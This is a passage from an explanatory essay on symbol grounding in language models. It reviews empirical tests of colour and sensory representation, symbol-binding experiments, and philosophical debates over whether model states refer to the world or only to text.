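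The reply is probably right that models use information about kinds, but accepting it means we can no longer infer that a model represents a particular thing from its fluent talk about that thing. A state that is the same for every unknown athlete can't represent any particular one. A habit theorist can also describe the general route as a learned link from the word "sport" to a list of sports. To show that the route represents athletes, researchers would need to find a state that the model uses to answer many different questions about them, and then show that changing this state changes all the answers to match.

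A short text can give a model specific information about a nonexistent person that the name alone doesn't provide. If a prompt states that Wilson Brown plays for a team in Leeds and keeps his boots in a biscuit tin, the model can link those details to his name, using labels like those it uses to track which object is in which box. It can then use the details to answer questions about him.

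## What have tests of grounding found?

Most tests of grounding compare a text-only model's answers, or the geometry of its activations, with a measure of human perception, such as how different two colours look or how strongly people connect a word with smell. A close match means that the model has recovered some of the structure of colours or smells. It doesn't show what, if anything, connects the model to them, so these experiments test for a likely result of grounding rather than grounding itself.

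### Colours as points in a space

The usual standard for colour is CIELAB, a system that gives every colour three coordinates: its lightness ($L^*$), its position between green and red ($a^*$) and its position between blue and yellow ($b^*$). The distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look:

$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(\Delta L^*)^2 + (\Delta a^*)^2 + (\Delta b^*)^2}$$

Under controlled conditions, people can just notice a difference of about 2.3 units.

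Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared the distances between colours in CIELAB with the distances between language models' vectors for 18 one-word colour terms. In CIELAB, red is closer to orange than to blue, so in a model with the same structure, the vector for "red" should be closer to the vector for "orange" than to the vector for "blue". The two sets of distances matched better than chance. But *From task structures to world models* (2023) puts the correlation at only about 0.2 and considers such a weak match revealing, because colour space is simple and the training text presumably contains a great deal about colour.

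Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model given the names of some colours could name others. They gave GPT-3 about 60 examples that paired a colour's name with its RGB code, three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. The examples were the primary and secondary colours plus 57 others from one region of the colour space, such as shades of red. GPT-3 then had to name colours from other regions, such as navy blue, from their codes.

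Many web pages list colour names beside their codes, so GPT-3 might have memorised the answers. To test this, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space by 90, 180 or 270 degrees and repeated the experiment. Every name now had a new code, so a model that recited memorised pairs would fail. But the relations between the colours stayed the same, so navy blue was still close to blue and far from yellow. They compare this to being lost in the woods, where someone who is wrongly told that east is north can still infer that west is south from how the directions are related. In a further control, they paired names with codes at random, which destroyed the relations as well.

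The table shows how often one of the model's three sampled answers was correct.

| Model | Normal codes | Rotated codes | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 34% | 36% | 13% |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 19% | 18% | 16% |

GPT-3 did as well with rotated codes as with normal ones, and Yetman argues that a look-up table could hardly have done so.

The result rules out memorised pairs as the main explanation, but a cruder method might account for some of it. A model could find the example whose three numbers were closest to the new code and repeat its name, and the answer could count as correct even if it matched only part of the right name, such as "blue" for "navy blue". This method would work equally well with normal and rotated codes and fail with random pairs. Patel and Pavlick accept that a rough sense of which numbers are close may be enough for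 their colour task. When they required the exact name, accuracy was lower but followed the same pattern, so the cruder method is probably not the full explanation.

In the rotated condition, GPT-3 also learned the false codes as easily as the true ones. This suggests that the relations between words it had learned from text don't determine which point in the space is red, and that it had to get this from the examples in the prompt. Similarly, a map built from word counts fits the real layout and its mirror image equally well.

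### Newer models and colour

Later models give answers about colour that are much closer to people's. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked three GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours given as hex codes, which are another way of writing RGB values. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, and the older models' correlations were above 0.6. The hex codes make the task easier, because a model can judge two colours similar by comparing the digits.

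Choosing a name for a colour depends more on how people use the words. Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the codes of 330 colours and a list of 15 names. Its choices agreed with those of English speakers at 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement, while people in an earlier laboratory experiment scored 0.73. GPT-4 overused "turquoise", which was its main name for 46 of the colours, compared with 15 for people. When prompted in Russian, it distinguished light blue from dark blue, as Russian speakers do.

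Evidence from inside the models is weaker. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, compared activations for colour descriptions with the CIELAB colour space at every layer. Their measure is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for random data. In samples of 122 English descriptions, scores for five text-only models peaked between 0.20 and 0.26 and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer. The match was three to four times better for descriptions that contain a basic colour word, such as "bright red", than for others, such as "dull teal".

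In three of the five models, the best match was at layer 0, which holds a fixed vector for each word before any layer has processed it. The structure in those models therefore seems to come mostly from these fixed vectors, which co-occurrence statistics could produce. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the geometry reflects how languages name colours more than how people see them.

Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, used hex codes instead of colour names. In Llama-3-8B they found a clear colour wheel that was strongest some way into the network and then weakened. A hex code contains no colour word, so the network has to combine the digits before it can place the colour, which may explain the difference. Singh and Chopra found similar patterns for musical pitch and taste, but warn that a match with human perceptual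 geometry isn't evidence of human-like perception. Neither group edited the activations, so we can't tell whether the models use this geometry when they write about colour.

A model can also get directions in colour space right but distances wrong. In *ColorRef*, Loyola, Hoyos-Idrobo and colleagues (2026) gave models a starting colour and asked them to make it redder, darker or yellower by different amounts. Qwen3-14B usually moved the colour the right way, and moved it further for "much" than for "a little". But its typical steps towards red were 1.1 CIELAB units for "a little", 6.8 for "somewhat" and 76.3 for "much". Most people can't see a change of 1.1 units, while 76.3 is very large. When the researchers measured each model's typical steps and chose their wording to suit, the average error after one correction fell from 12.4 to 6.9 units for Qwen3-14B and from 11.1 to 5.9 for Gemma 4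 12B.

### How things smell and feel

Colour is unusual because people have given it numerical codes and written about them at length. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested a much wider range of experience with about 4,442 words. They took people's ratings of these words from two large surveys and put the same questions to four models. The questions covered 18 dimensions in three groups:

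- **Non-sensorimotor (7 dimensions):** for example, how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine the thing is.
- **Sensory (6 dimensions):** how far people experience it by sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body.
- **Motor (5 dimensions):** how far they experience it through actions of the hands, legs, mouth, head or torso.

People don't fully agree on how much they experience a flower by smelling it, so Xu and colleagues used agreement between pairs of people as the benchmark. The table counts the dimensions on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other.

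| Model | Training data | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The text-trained models therefore reached the human benchmark on some questions about emotion and importance, but never on questions about the senses or movement. The researchers also compared how the ratings arranged words, such as whether "pasta" was closer to "noodles" than to "roses". The models again matched people best on ratings that didn't involve the senses or movement. The results changed little when the researchers controlled for how concrete the words were. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may seldom describe movements in text, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

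To estimate the effect of training on images, the researchers first measured how strongly people's ratings on each dimension correlate with their ratings for vision. The correlation was strong for ease of imagining (0.69) and almost zero for taste (0.01). They then checked on which dimensions GPT-4 had improved over GPT-3.5. The correlation with vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement across dimensions. It accounted for 26% when they compared Gemini with PaLM.

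These figures fit the idea that images help, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its training on images, and Xu and colleagues had few details of how companies trained the models. The similarity ratings that Marjieh and colleagues collected are evidence against the idea. GPT-4's advantage over the average of the older models was 0.15 for colour and 0.16 for both pitch and taste. If images were responsible, the gain should have been larger for colour. Marjieh and colleagues think that better training text explains the gain.

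Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion and movement. Larger models did better, and the best model's average correlation with people was 0.76. Because people disagree with each other, the highest correlation the researchers could expect was about 0.87.

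The gap was much wider when the task was to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". Chlapanis and colleagues sorted the answers into sensorimotor, emotional, social and purely verbal properties, and measured whether models and people used each kind for the same words. No model's correlation exceeded 0.38, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.97, and larger models were not reliably better. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer properties related to emotions and inner states than people did.

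A habit theorist would expect models that list properties freely to rely on word associations. But further training after the predictive stage also seems to contribute to the gap between models and people, since models without it were moderately closer to people. A model may also contain the relevant information even when its answers don't show it. Two Gemma 3 models gave poor sensory ratings, but Chlapanis and colleagues found internal features in them that correlated with people's ratings on every dimension examined, mostly at 0.6 to 0.8. These figures are somewhat inflated because each comes from the best-matching feature. Strengthening these features in the smaller model made it list more properties of the matching kind, although the researchers treat this only as a check on what the features track.

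### What people blind from birth know about colour

Trott notes in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* that if humanlike understanding of language depends on bodily experience, models trained on text alone can't understand it as people do. Studying people blind from birth tests part of this idea, because they learned what they know about colour without seeing it.

Blind people know a good deal about colour. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults*, found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow, but that the two groups reasoned about colour in similar ways. Both inferred that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars are, and they gave similar explanations. They also made similar inferences about invented objects, which no one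 could have told them about. Blind people therefore seem to learn how colour works from talk more readily than they learn which thing has which colour.

Brain-imaging studies from 2018 and 2020 support the idea that people can store knowledge of colour without having seen it. In both blind and sighted people, knowledge of objects' colours involves a region near the front of the temporal lobe that is important for language and concepts. The blind participants' visual cortex showed no sign of representing colour.

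This evidence counts against the claim that nobody can reason well about colour without seeing it. It is weaker evidence that language alone is enough, because blind people also peel bananas, stop at road crossings and ask sighted people questions. Xu and colleagues point out that touch and other sensations can supply some of what sight would, so studies of blind people can't isolate the contribution of language. Studies of text-only models do isolate it, but these models are trained on far more language than any person hears. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text.

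Language models and blind people also have different gaps in knowledge. Blind people are less likely to share some facts with sighted people, such as the usual colour of a banana, but many sentences state these facts, so a model can learn them from text. A model's correct answer about one of them is therefore poor evidence that it has the kind of understanding blind people showed with invented objects.

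### Two tokens for every word

All these tests compare a fully trained model with people. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead trained small models from scratch and watched links form between words and the scenes in which people use them (*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*).

The researchers used transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes on what was happening, such as a child taking a book from her mother. Their software gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. The two tokens for "book" were as different to the network as "book" and "horse". The network therefore couldn't copy the word from the notes to the speech, and had to learn from the transcripts that the two tokens go together.

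To test the link, the researchers gave a model a scene in which a child asked for a new book, followed by the spoken words "I love this". They measured the probability of the speech token for "book", then replaced the book in the scene with one of 99 other things, such as a toy, and measured it again. For a word $v$, the *grounding information gain* is the average of

$$\log \frac{P(v \text{ in speech} \mid v \text{ in the scene})}{P(v \text{ in speech} \mid \text{something else in the scene})}$$

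over all the replacements and ten sentence patterns. If "book" has a probability of 4% after the matching scene and 1% after the others, the gain is $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$. A gain of zero means that the scene makes no difference.

The gain grew steadily during training in transformers but stayed small in LSTMs. Wu and colleagues explain that an LSTM has to compress everything it has processed into a running state, which it can't search for the relevant item, whereas a transformer can use attention to retrieve information directly from the scene token. Mamba-2, a newer design that also carries a running state, learned the link too, so attention isn't the only way to learn it.

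### The heads that carry the scene

Wu and colleagues searched a 12-layer transformer for attention heads through which the scene influences the next word. They call a head an *aggregate head* if at least 30% of its influence on the prediction flows from the scene token to the position just before the spoken word. When the scene mentions a painting of a horse and the speech so far is "my favorite animal is the", one such head in layer 7 carries information from the scene's "horse" to the final "the", making the spoken "horse" more likely.

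Other heads, in layers 3 and 4, collect information from earlier words at the scene token. Wu and colleagues call these *gather heads*. They switched off each type in turn and measured *surprisal*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct word. It rises as the word becomes less likely. Late in training, surprisal was 4.77 with every head on.

| Heads switched off | Surprisal | Same number of random heads switched off |
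|---|---|---|
| Aggregate heads (about 7) | 5.62 | 4.76 |
| Gather heads (about 6) | 4.69 | 4.79 |

Disabling the aggregate heads made the correct word a little less than half as likely on average (assuming natural logarithms), while disabling random heads made almost no difference. The gather heads did not matter here, perhaps because the test scenes were so simple that the scene token already carried enough information.

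Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned only which pairs of tokens often appear near each other. Early in training, the gain was larger for words whose two tokens had appeared together more often. This relationship later weakened while the gain kept growing, so they conclude that co-occurrence can't fully explain the link. Their evidence rules out a simple version of that explanation. But a link learned entirely from co-occurrence could show the same pattern, because once the model has had enough examples of even the rarer words, more examples make little difference.

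### Is a link between tokens grounding?

The experiment with transcripts uses no actual book, only a typed symbol, the scene token, which the network has learned to match with another symbol. A bilingual dictionary links "book" to "livre" in the same way, but nobody would learn what either word refers to from that link alone. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can be seen as a study of symbol binding, the pairing of symbols with each other. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who named the symbol grounding problem in 1990, wanted symbols to connect to things through perception and action.

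The mechanism also resembles one that models use for ordinary text. When a model answers that Ruth's ring is in the teapot, attention brings information from an earlier word to the place where the answer begins. If this transfer were enough for grounding, every successful retrieval from a story would ground a word, even one for something that never existed.

In a further experiment, closer to what Harnad had in mind, Wu and colleagues replaced the written scenes with photographs and the children's speech with dialogues about them. A separate network, trained only on images, turned each photograph into vectors, so no text had shaped the visual information. For the mismatched scenes, an image generator painted over the object in question. Transformers again gave the right word a higher probability when the object was visible, although the effect was smaller. Switching off 13 heads that strongly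 linked the object's part of the picture to the next word raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.40, while switching off random heads raised it to 7.87.

In this version, light from a real book helped to make the photograph, and the photograph changes what the model writes, so the model has a causal connection to the book that the typed scene token didn't provide. But the model can't pick up the book or check whether it has named it correctly, and it learned to link the picture to the word only because doing so helped it predict the dialogue. Under some theories of grounding, such a connection would be enough, while others require the system to act on the thing or to have some stake in getting it right.

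## Are a model's representations about the world or only about text?

Suppose a language model has an internal state that matches the latitude of Paris and uses it to answer questions about the city. The state might be about Paris itself, or about the word "Paris" and the words that people write near it. In either case, a probe would recover the same number, and editing the state would change the same answers.

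To say whether a model's internal state is about the world or only about text, we have to say what would count as an error in it. Suppose every atlas and website places a village 50 kilometres too far north, and a model has learned this position. The model's state is wrong if it is about the village, but right if it is about what people have written.

### A room, a dictionary and an octopus

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a book of rules for handling them. To a Chinese speaker outside, the characters going in and out look like a perfect conversation, but nobody in the room understands it (*An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

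Searle's Chinese room argument depends on the premise that rules for handling symbols by their shape are never enough to produce meaning. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland put this premise as "Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics". Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that this is an empirical claim and may be false. The premise must also hold for the whole room, not just the man in it. Searle thought it would hold even if the room had cameras and microphones, because their signals would supply "just more Chinese", in the words of *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025).

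The *symbol grounding problem*, which Harnad posed in 1990, is how the meaning of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself, and not be "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more characters that need defining. Harnad's premise is that symbols can't all get their meaning from definitions. This is weaker than Searle's premise, because it allows a machine's symbols to have meaning if some of them connect to something other than symbols.

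Emily Bender and Alexander Koller updated the problem for language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of the messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one speaker to the other. It has never perceived the coconuts they write about. Bender and Koller's premise is that meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate, and that nobody can learn this relation from form alone.

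They also predicted that the octopus would fail if someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult. Language models often answer such questions plausibly, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, so answering well turned out to require less than Bender and Koller expected. Their premise about meaning still stands, because it doesn't depend on how good the answers are or on the octopus having nothing in its head. Even if the octopus had a detailed internal map of how the signals relate to one another, they could still deny that any part of the map is about coconuts.

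### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière (first circulated 2023, published 2026) argue that some states of language models are about the world. They begin by distinguishing five things that researchers call grounding.

| Kind | What it connects a representation to | Example for "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | The thing itself | The city |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory or motor representations in the same system | A stored image of the Eiffel Tower |
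| Relational | Other words or concepts | "France", "capital" |
| Communicative | Another speaker's interpretation | Agreement that both mean the city in France, not the one in Texas |
| Epistemic | A store of information | An entry in a database |

They argue that only referential grounding can solve the problem, because the other kinds connect one representation to another. A stored image of the Eiffel Tower doesn't help unless something makes the image about the tower, and the same is true of a database entry or another speaker's thoughts. They allow a partial exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences those words permit.

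For an account of referential grounding they turn to *teleosemantics*, a family of theories that explain what a state represents partly by its biological or learned function. They take two conditions from these theories:

1. **Causal information.** The state carries information about a thing because of a causal connection with it, as smoke carries information about fire.
2. **Selection.** Evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carried that information, which gives the state the function of carrying it.

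The selection condition is there to make error possible. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, so a heart that doesn't pump is defective. Some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene, whereas smoke can't misrepresent anything because it has no such function.

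A text-only model has never been in contact with Paris, but its training text comes from people who have. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this indirect connection satisfies the causal condition. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it.

Selection is harder to establish, since the immediate task in training is to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the later stage, in which developers adjust a model to suit human preferences. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the more accurate one. Training then makes the chosen answers more likely and favours internal states that help produce them. An answer's accuracy depends on how things are, so these states acquire the function of tracking the world.

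More tentatively, they argue that predicting text can sometimes be enough. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a network can save capacity by tracking situations instead of memorising descriptions. Their main example is Othello-GPT's record of the board. They expect this to happen only in limited domains, because ordinary text has few rules as strict as a board game's.

On this account, cameras and robot bodies matter less than one might expect. In SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never change the model, so the model's states gain no new function from the robot's movements. Some newer systems do train on whether their own actions succeed, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think this training can strengthen the connection between a system's states and the world.

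### The argument applied to a latitude

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes read latitudes from a state in Llama-2, and that state is a good test of the argument. It easily satisfies the causal condition. Paris's position affects its weather, its neighbours and its train journeys. People wrote about all of these, and training on their writing shaped the network, so the match between the state and the city's latitude is not a coincidence.

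The selection condition also requires that the network use the state. The evidence that it uses latitudes is indirect, because the interventions by Gurnee and Tegmark and by Modell changed the dates of songs, films and books, not the latitudes of cities. Researchers could run the same kind of test on latitudes, so we will assume that the model does use them.

Pre-training presumably kept the state because it helped the network predict how sentences such as "Paris is north of" continue. For the misplaced village, the same training would have rewarded the position given in the atlases, so we could say that it selected for tracking text. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that states of this kind were useful because real positions had shaped the text. On this view, the village is a rare case in which a state whose function is to track real positions gets one wrong.

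The same training history fits both the view that a model's representations are about the world and the view that they are only about text. This is the disjunction problem, as with the state that responds to dogs and to a badly lit horse. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider it misguided to worry about such choices when a theory of content is meant to help explain behaviour. That is reasonable for dogs and horses, but with language models the choice between the world and text is the question at issue.

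Feedback on accuracy could settle the choice if the judge doesn't rely on the same text. A judge who measured the village's position with a satellite receiver would reward the true position, while one who looked it up in the atlas would reward the mistake. The feedback would also have to affect this state. Pre-training had already produced a map of the world, and few judges can have compared answers about latitude. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to make the difference between having meaning and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that they claimed only that it changes what counts as success, not that it makes models impressive. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning gave a function to any state it didn't affect.

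The argument therefore works best for facts that judges check against the world and that fine-tuning reinforces. It fails for Ruth's ring, which never existed and so caused nothing. Under the causal condition, a record of where the ring is can be about the story but not about the ring itself.

### Whether some contact is necessary

Harnad rejected this solution soon after the first version appeared. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he distinguishes direct from indirect grounding. "Apple" is directly grounded for a person who can recognise and handle apples. That person can learn many other words, though not all, indirectly through descriptions.

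Suppose a dictionary defines "hot" as "not cold" and "cold" as "not hot". A reader who knows neither word can't get started, but one who learned "hot" by touching a stove can work out "cold", and then any word whose definition depends on it. Harnad and his colleagues looked for the smallest set of words that would break every such circle in a dictionary, and found that about 1,000 were enough. Harnad thinks blind people can learn about colour from conversation because they have grounded enough other words through their own experience, but a language model has no such words to start from.

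Coelho Mollo and Millière dismissed sensorimotor grounding because they took it to link only one representation to another. But Harnad means the ability to pick out real apples and do things with them, so their objection doesn't apply to his view. He also asks what would make words mean something *to* the system, while they set understanding aside and ask only what its states are about. He is more willing than Searle was to accept that a machine could understand. He writes that he would be ready to believe that a robot understands its words if it acted independently and nobody could tell its abilities from a person's over a lifetime. He has since repeated, in *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, that understanding "can only come from bottom-up sensorimotor grounding".

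Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects more directly to the use of teleosemantics. He accepts that training is a form of selection, but argues that it selects for acceptable text. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so its states are tested against the same world they represent. When a human judge rewards accuracy, the judge compares text with their own beliefs, and the model receives only a score. In Cojocariu's view, the model's connection to the world is therefore derived from the judge's.

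Borrowing a standard of success doesn't by itself seem to rule out representing the world. Police trainers decide which smells earn a sniffer dog its reward, but the dog still responds to the drug, not to the trainers' opinions. However, the dog can smell the drug, and Cojocariu's other objection is that a language model has no comparable contact with the world. The cells in a frog's eye that detect a fly stop firing when it leaves, whereas a model's stored states stay the same when the world changes, until someone writes about the change and developers retrain the model. He imagines settlers taking a model trained on Earth to Mars, where it still generates advice to step outside for fresh air.

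The advice would be deadly because it is out of date, but it would still be about Mars. People's beliefs go out of date in the same way. If a friend moves house without telling us, our belief about where she lives is false, but it is still about her. Cojocariu compares a model to a map drawn from other maps by someone who never visited the terrain. Many real maps are made this way, and we still call them maps of the terrain and correct them when they don't match it.

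The objection is stronger against the comparison with uranium. Unlike a language model, people who know uranium only from books have seen, touched and moved plenty of other things. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a model's complete dependence on other people is a substantial difference from the biological case. The difference matters only if a system must have direct contact with something before indirect contact can count, and neither side has an argument about this that the other would have to accept.

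### Borrowed words

On another view, speakers can refer to things without any contact or special training, because reference belongs to a community. Someone named a city "Paris", and others passed the name on. A pupil who has never left Australia and believes only false things about Paris can still refer to it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models. They argue, as Rhee (2026) explains in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, that a model's input consists of strings with a history of people using them to refer, not bare strings. The model's use of "Paris" can continue that history.

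If they are right, the octopus's word "coconut" may refer to coconuts after all. But their argument concerns words, and the latitude state isn't a word, since nobody ever named anything with it or passed it on. A model's output could refer to Paris even if none of its internal states did. Rhee accepts the argument but adds that a history of use doesn't explain how a model selects what is relevant in context, such as facts about the Paris in France rather than the one in Texas. He thinks explaining this requires looking at how training turned patterns of human use into numerical relations inside the network.

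Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same dependence on people. They argue that models don't solve the grounding problem but circumvent it, by using text that humans have already grounded. Their analysis compares two routes from a person's question to claims about the world. In one, the person consults and interprets human writing. In the other, the person prompts a model and interprets its output. For a person in situation $h$, the model's route is sound if

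$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

where $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ is the set of claims that the person gets from the model, and $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ is the set that an ideal reader could get from reliable sources. Anything in the first set but not in the second is a hallucination. By this definition, a model that repeats the atlases' mistake about the village isn't hallucinating, although what it writes is false.

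This usefully describes how people get information from models, but it can't show that a model's states lack reference. Floridi and colleagues deliberately leave out what happens inside the model, and in their diagram a human supplies the meaning of the output. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept the whole diagram and still hold that some internal states are about the world.

Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, thinks that the symbol grounding problem doesn't apply to language models. He traces it to the computational theory of mind, on which thinking consists of operations on symbols in an inner language, and those symbols need something to give them meaning. He argues that natural language has this problem only if we adopt questionable theories of meaning, and that we have no good reason to suppose that models use an inner language. This may remove the question about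 a model's words, but it is less clear that it removes the one about the latitude state. Researchers have independent reasons to call some internal states representations, and we can ask what those represent without supposing that they form a language.

### Where the positions part

Søgaard sorts the debate into five standard positions. He separates *inferential semantics*, which concerns how pieces of text relate to each other (buying a car implies buying a vehicle), from *referential semantics*, which concerns how text relates to things. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill credit models with inferential semantics but not referential semantics. Holger Lyre argues in *Understanding AI* (2024) that models already have an elementary form of grounding.

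| Position | Inferential semantics | Referential semantics | Defended by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Only syntax | No | No | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| 2. Inference only | Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| 3. Internal structure | Yes | Yes, because it matches the structure of the world | Lyre |
| 4. Chains of use | Yes | Yes, because people used the words to refer | Mandelkern and Linzen |
| 5. Chatbots only | Yes | Only after human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |

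The last row doesn't fully fit Coelho Mollo and Millière, who now argue that prediction alone may be enough in limited domains. Søgaard himself defends a sixth position, that both internal structure and outside causes contribute. He suggests that structure may determine what a model's colour concepts are about, while chains of use determine what its names are about.

Søgaard's evidence for the third position is that researchers can often use a simple mapping to match a model's vectors with those of another language, or of a network trained on images. For some pairs of languages, they have extracted a bilingual dictionary without using any paired words. This is hard to explain if the vectors reflect only the accidents of one language. But Søgaard says this supports only *weak* reference, because the mapping connects the vectors to another representation of the world, not to the world itself.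 Coelho Mollo and Millière would presumably say that the image vectors need grounding too.

Søgaard argues against the fifth position by imagining a model so good that fine-tuning it into a chatbot leaves all its weights unchanged. The position implies that only the chatbot's words refer, even though the two models are identical. It also implies that if people copied both and posted the copies online, some copies would understand language and others wouldn't, although nobody could tell them apart. He considers this absurd.

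Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this kind of result. They imagine a network whose random starting numbers happen to equal those of a fully trained model, and they argue that its states aren't about anything, because it has no history of training. Likewise, a perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money. Søgaard's example shows that reference can't both depend on history and be determined from the numbers alone, but defenders of the historical view never thought that the numbers alone determined it.

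### What an experiment could change

Experiments have already affected the choice among the first three positions. If they had found no usable structure in models beyond word order, there would be little reason to look beyond the first position. The Othello edits and the swapped capitals in Claude 3.5 Haiku make the first position hard to maintain, although a defender of the second can accept both results.

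In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) set out what tests of this kind can establish. They separate, among other things, whether a system's symbols match a chosen standard of meaning, whether the system combines them correctly, whether a given mechanism contributes to success now, and whether training kept the mechanism for that reason. In a small simulated world, their agent interpreted single words accurately but failed on a combination it hadn't met before. They found evidence that a particular mechanism contributed to the agent's performance, but could not establish that training had kept it for that reason. They also treat a readout as part of the measuring instrument if researchers supply it. By that rule, the probe Gurnee and Tegmark used to turn Llama-2's activations into degrees of latitude is part of their instrument, not part of the model.

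Evidence about why training kept a state is harder to get, but researchers could look for it by training small models on text that misplaces certain towns, then rewarding some of the models for answers that match the true positions. If the reward moved the towns in a model's internal map, and answers to unrelated questions changed to match, feedback about the world would have shaped the state. If only the rewarded answers changed, the map would still reflect the text. The experiment would bear directly on Coelho Mollo and Millière's selection condition.

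No such result would persuade Harnad or Cojocariu, who think a system trained this way lacks the right kind of contact whatever its map looks like. Nor would it affect Mandelkern and Linzen's argument, which doesn't involve internal maps. Whether history matters at all is also a theoretical question. Some philosophers identify a part's function with what it contributes to the system now. On their view, an intervention showing that the model uses its latitude state is most of the evidence we need, and two identical models used in the same way can't differ in what their states are about. On the historical view they can, and no test of the finished models would reveal the difference. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether models could be just as successful without referential grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière have to answer yes for the network that got its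 numbers by chance.
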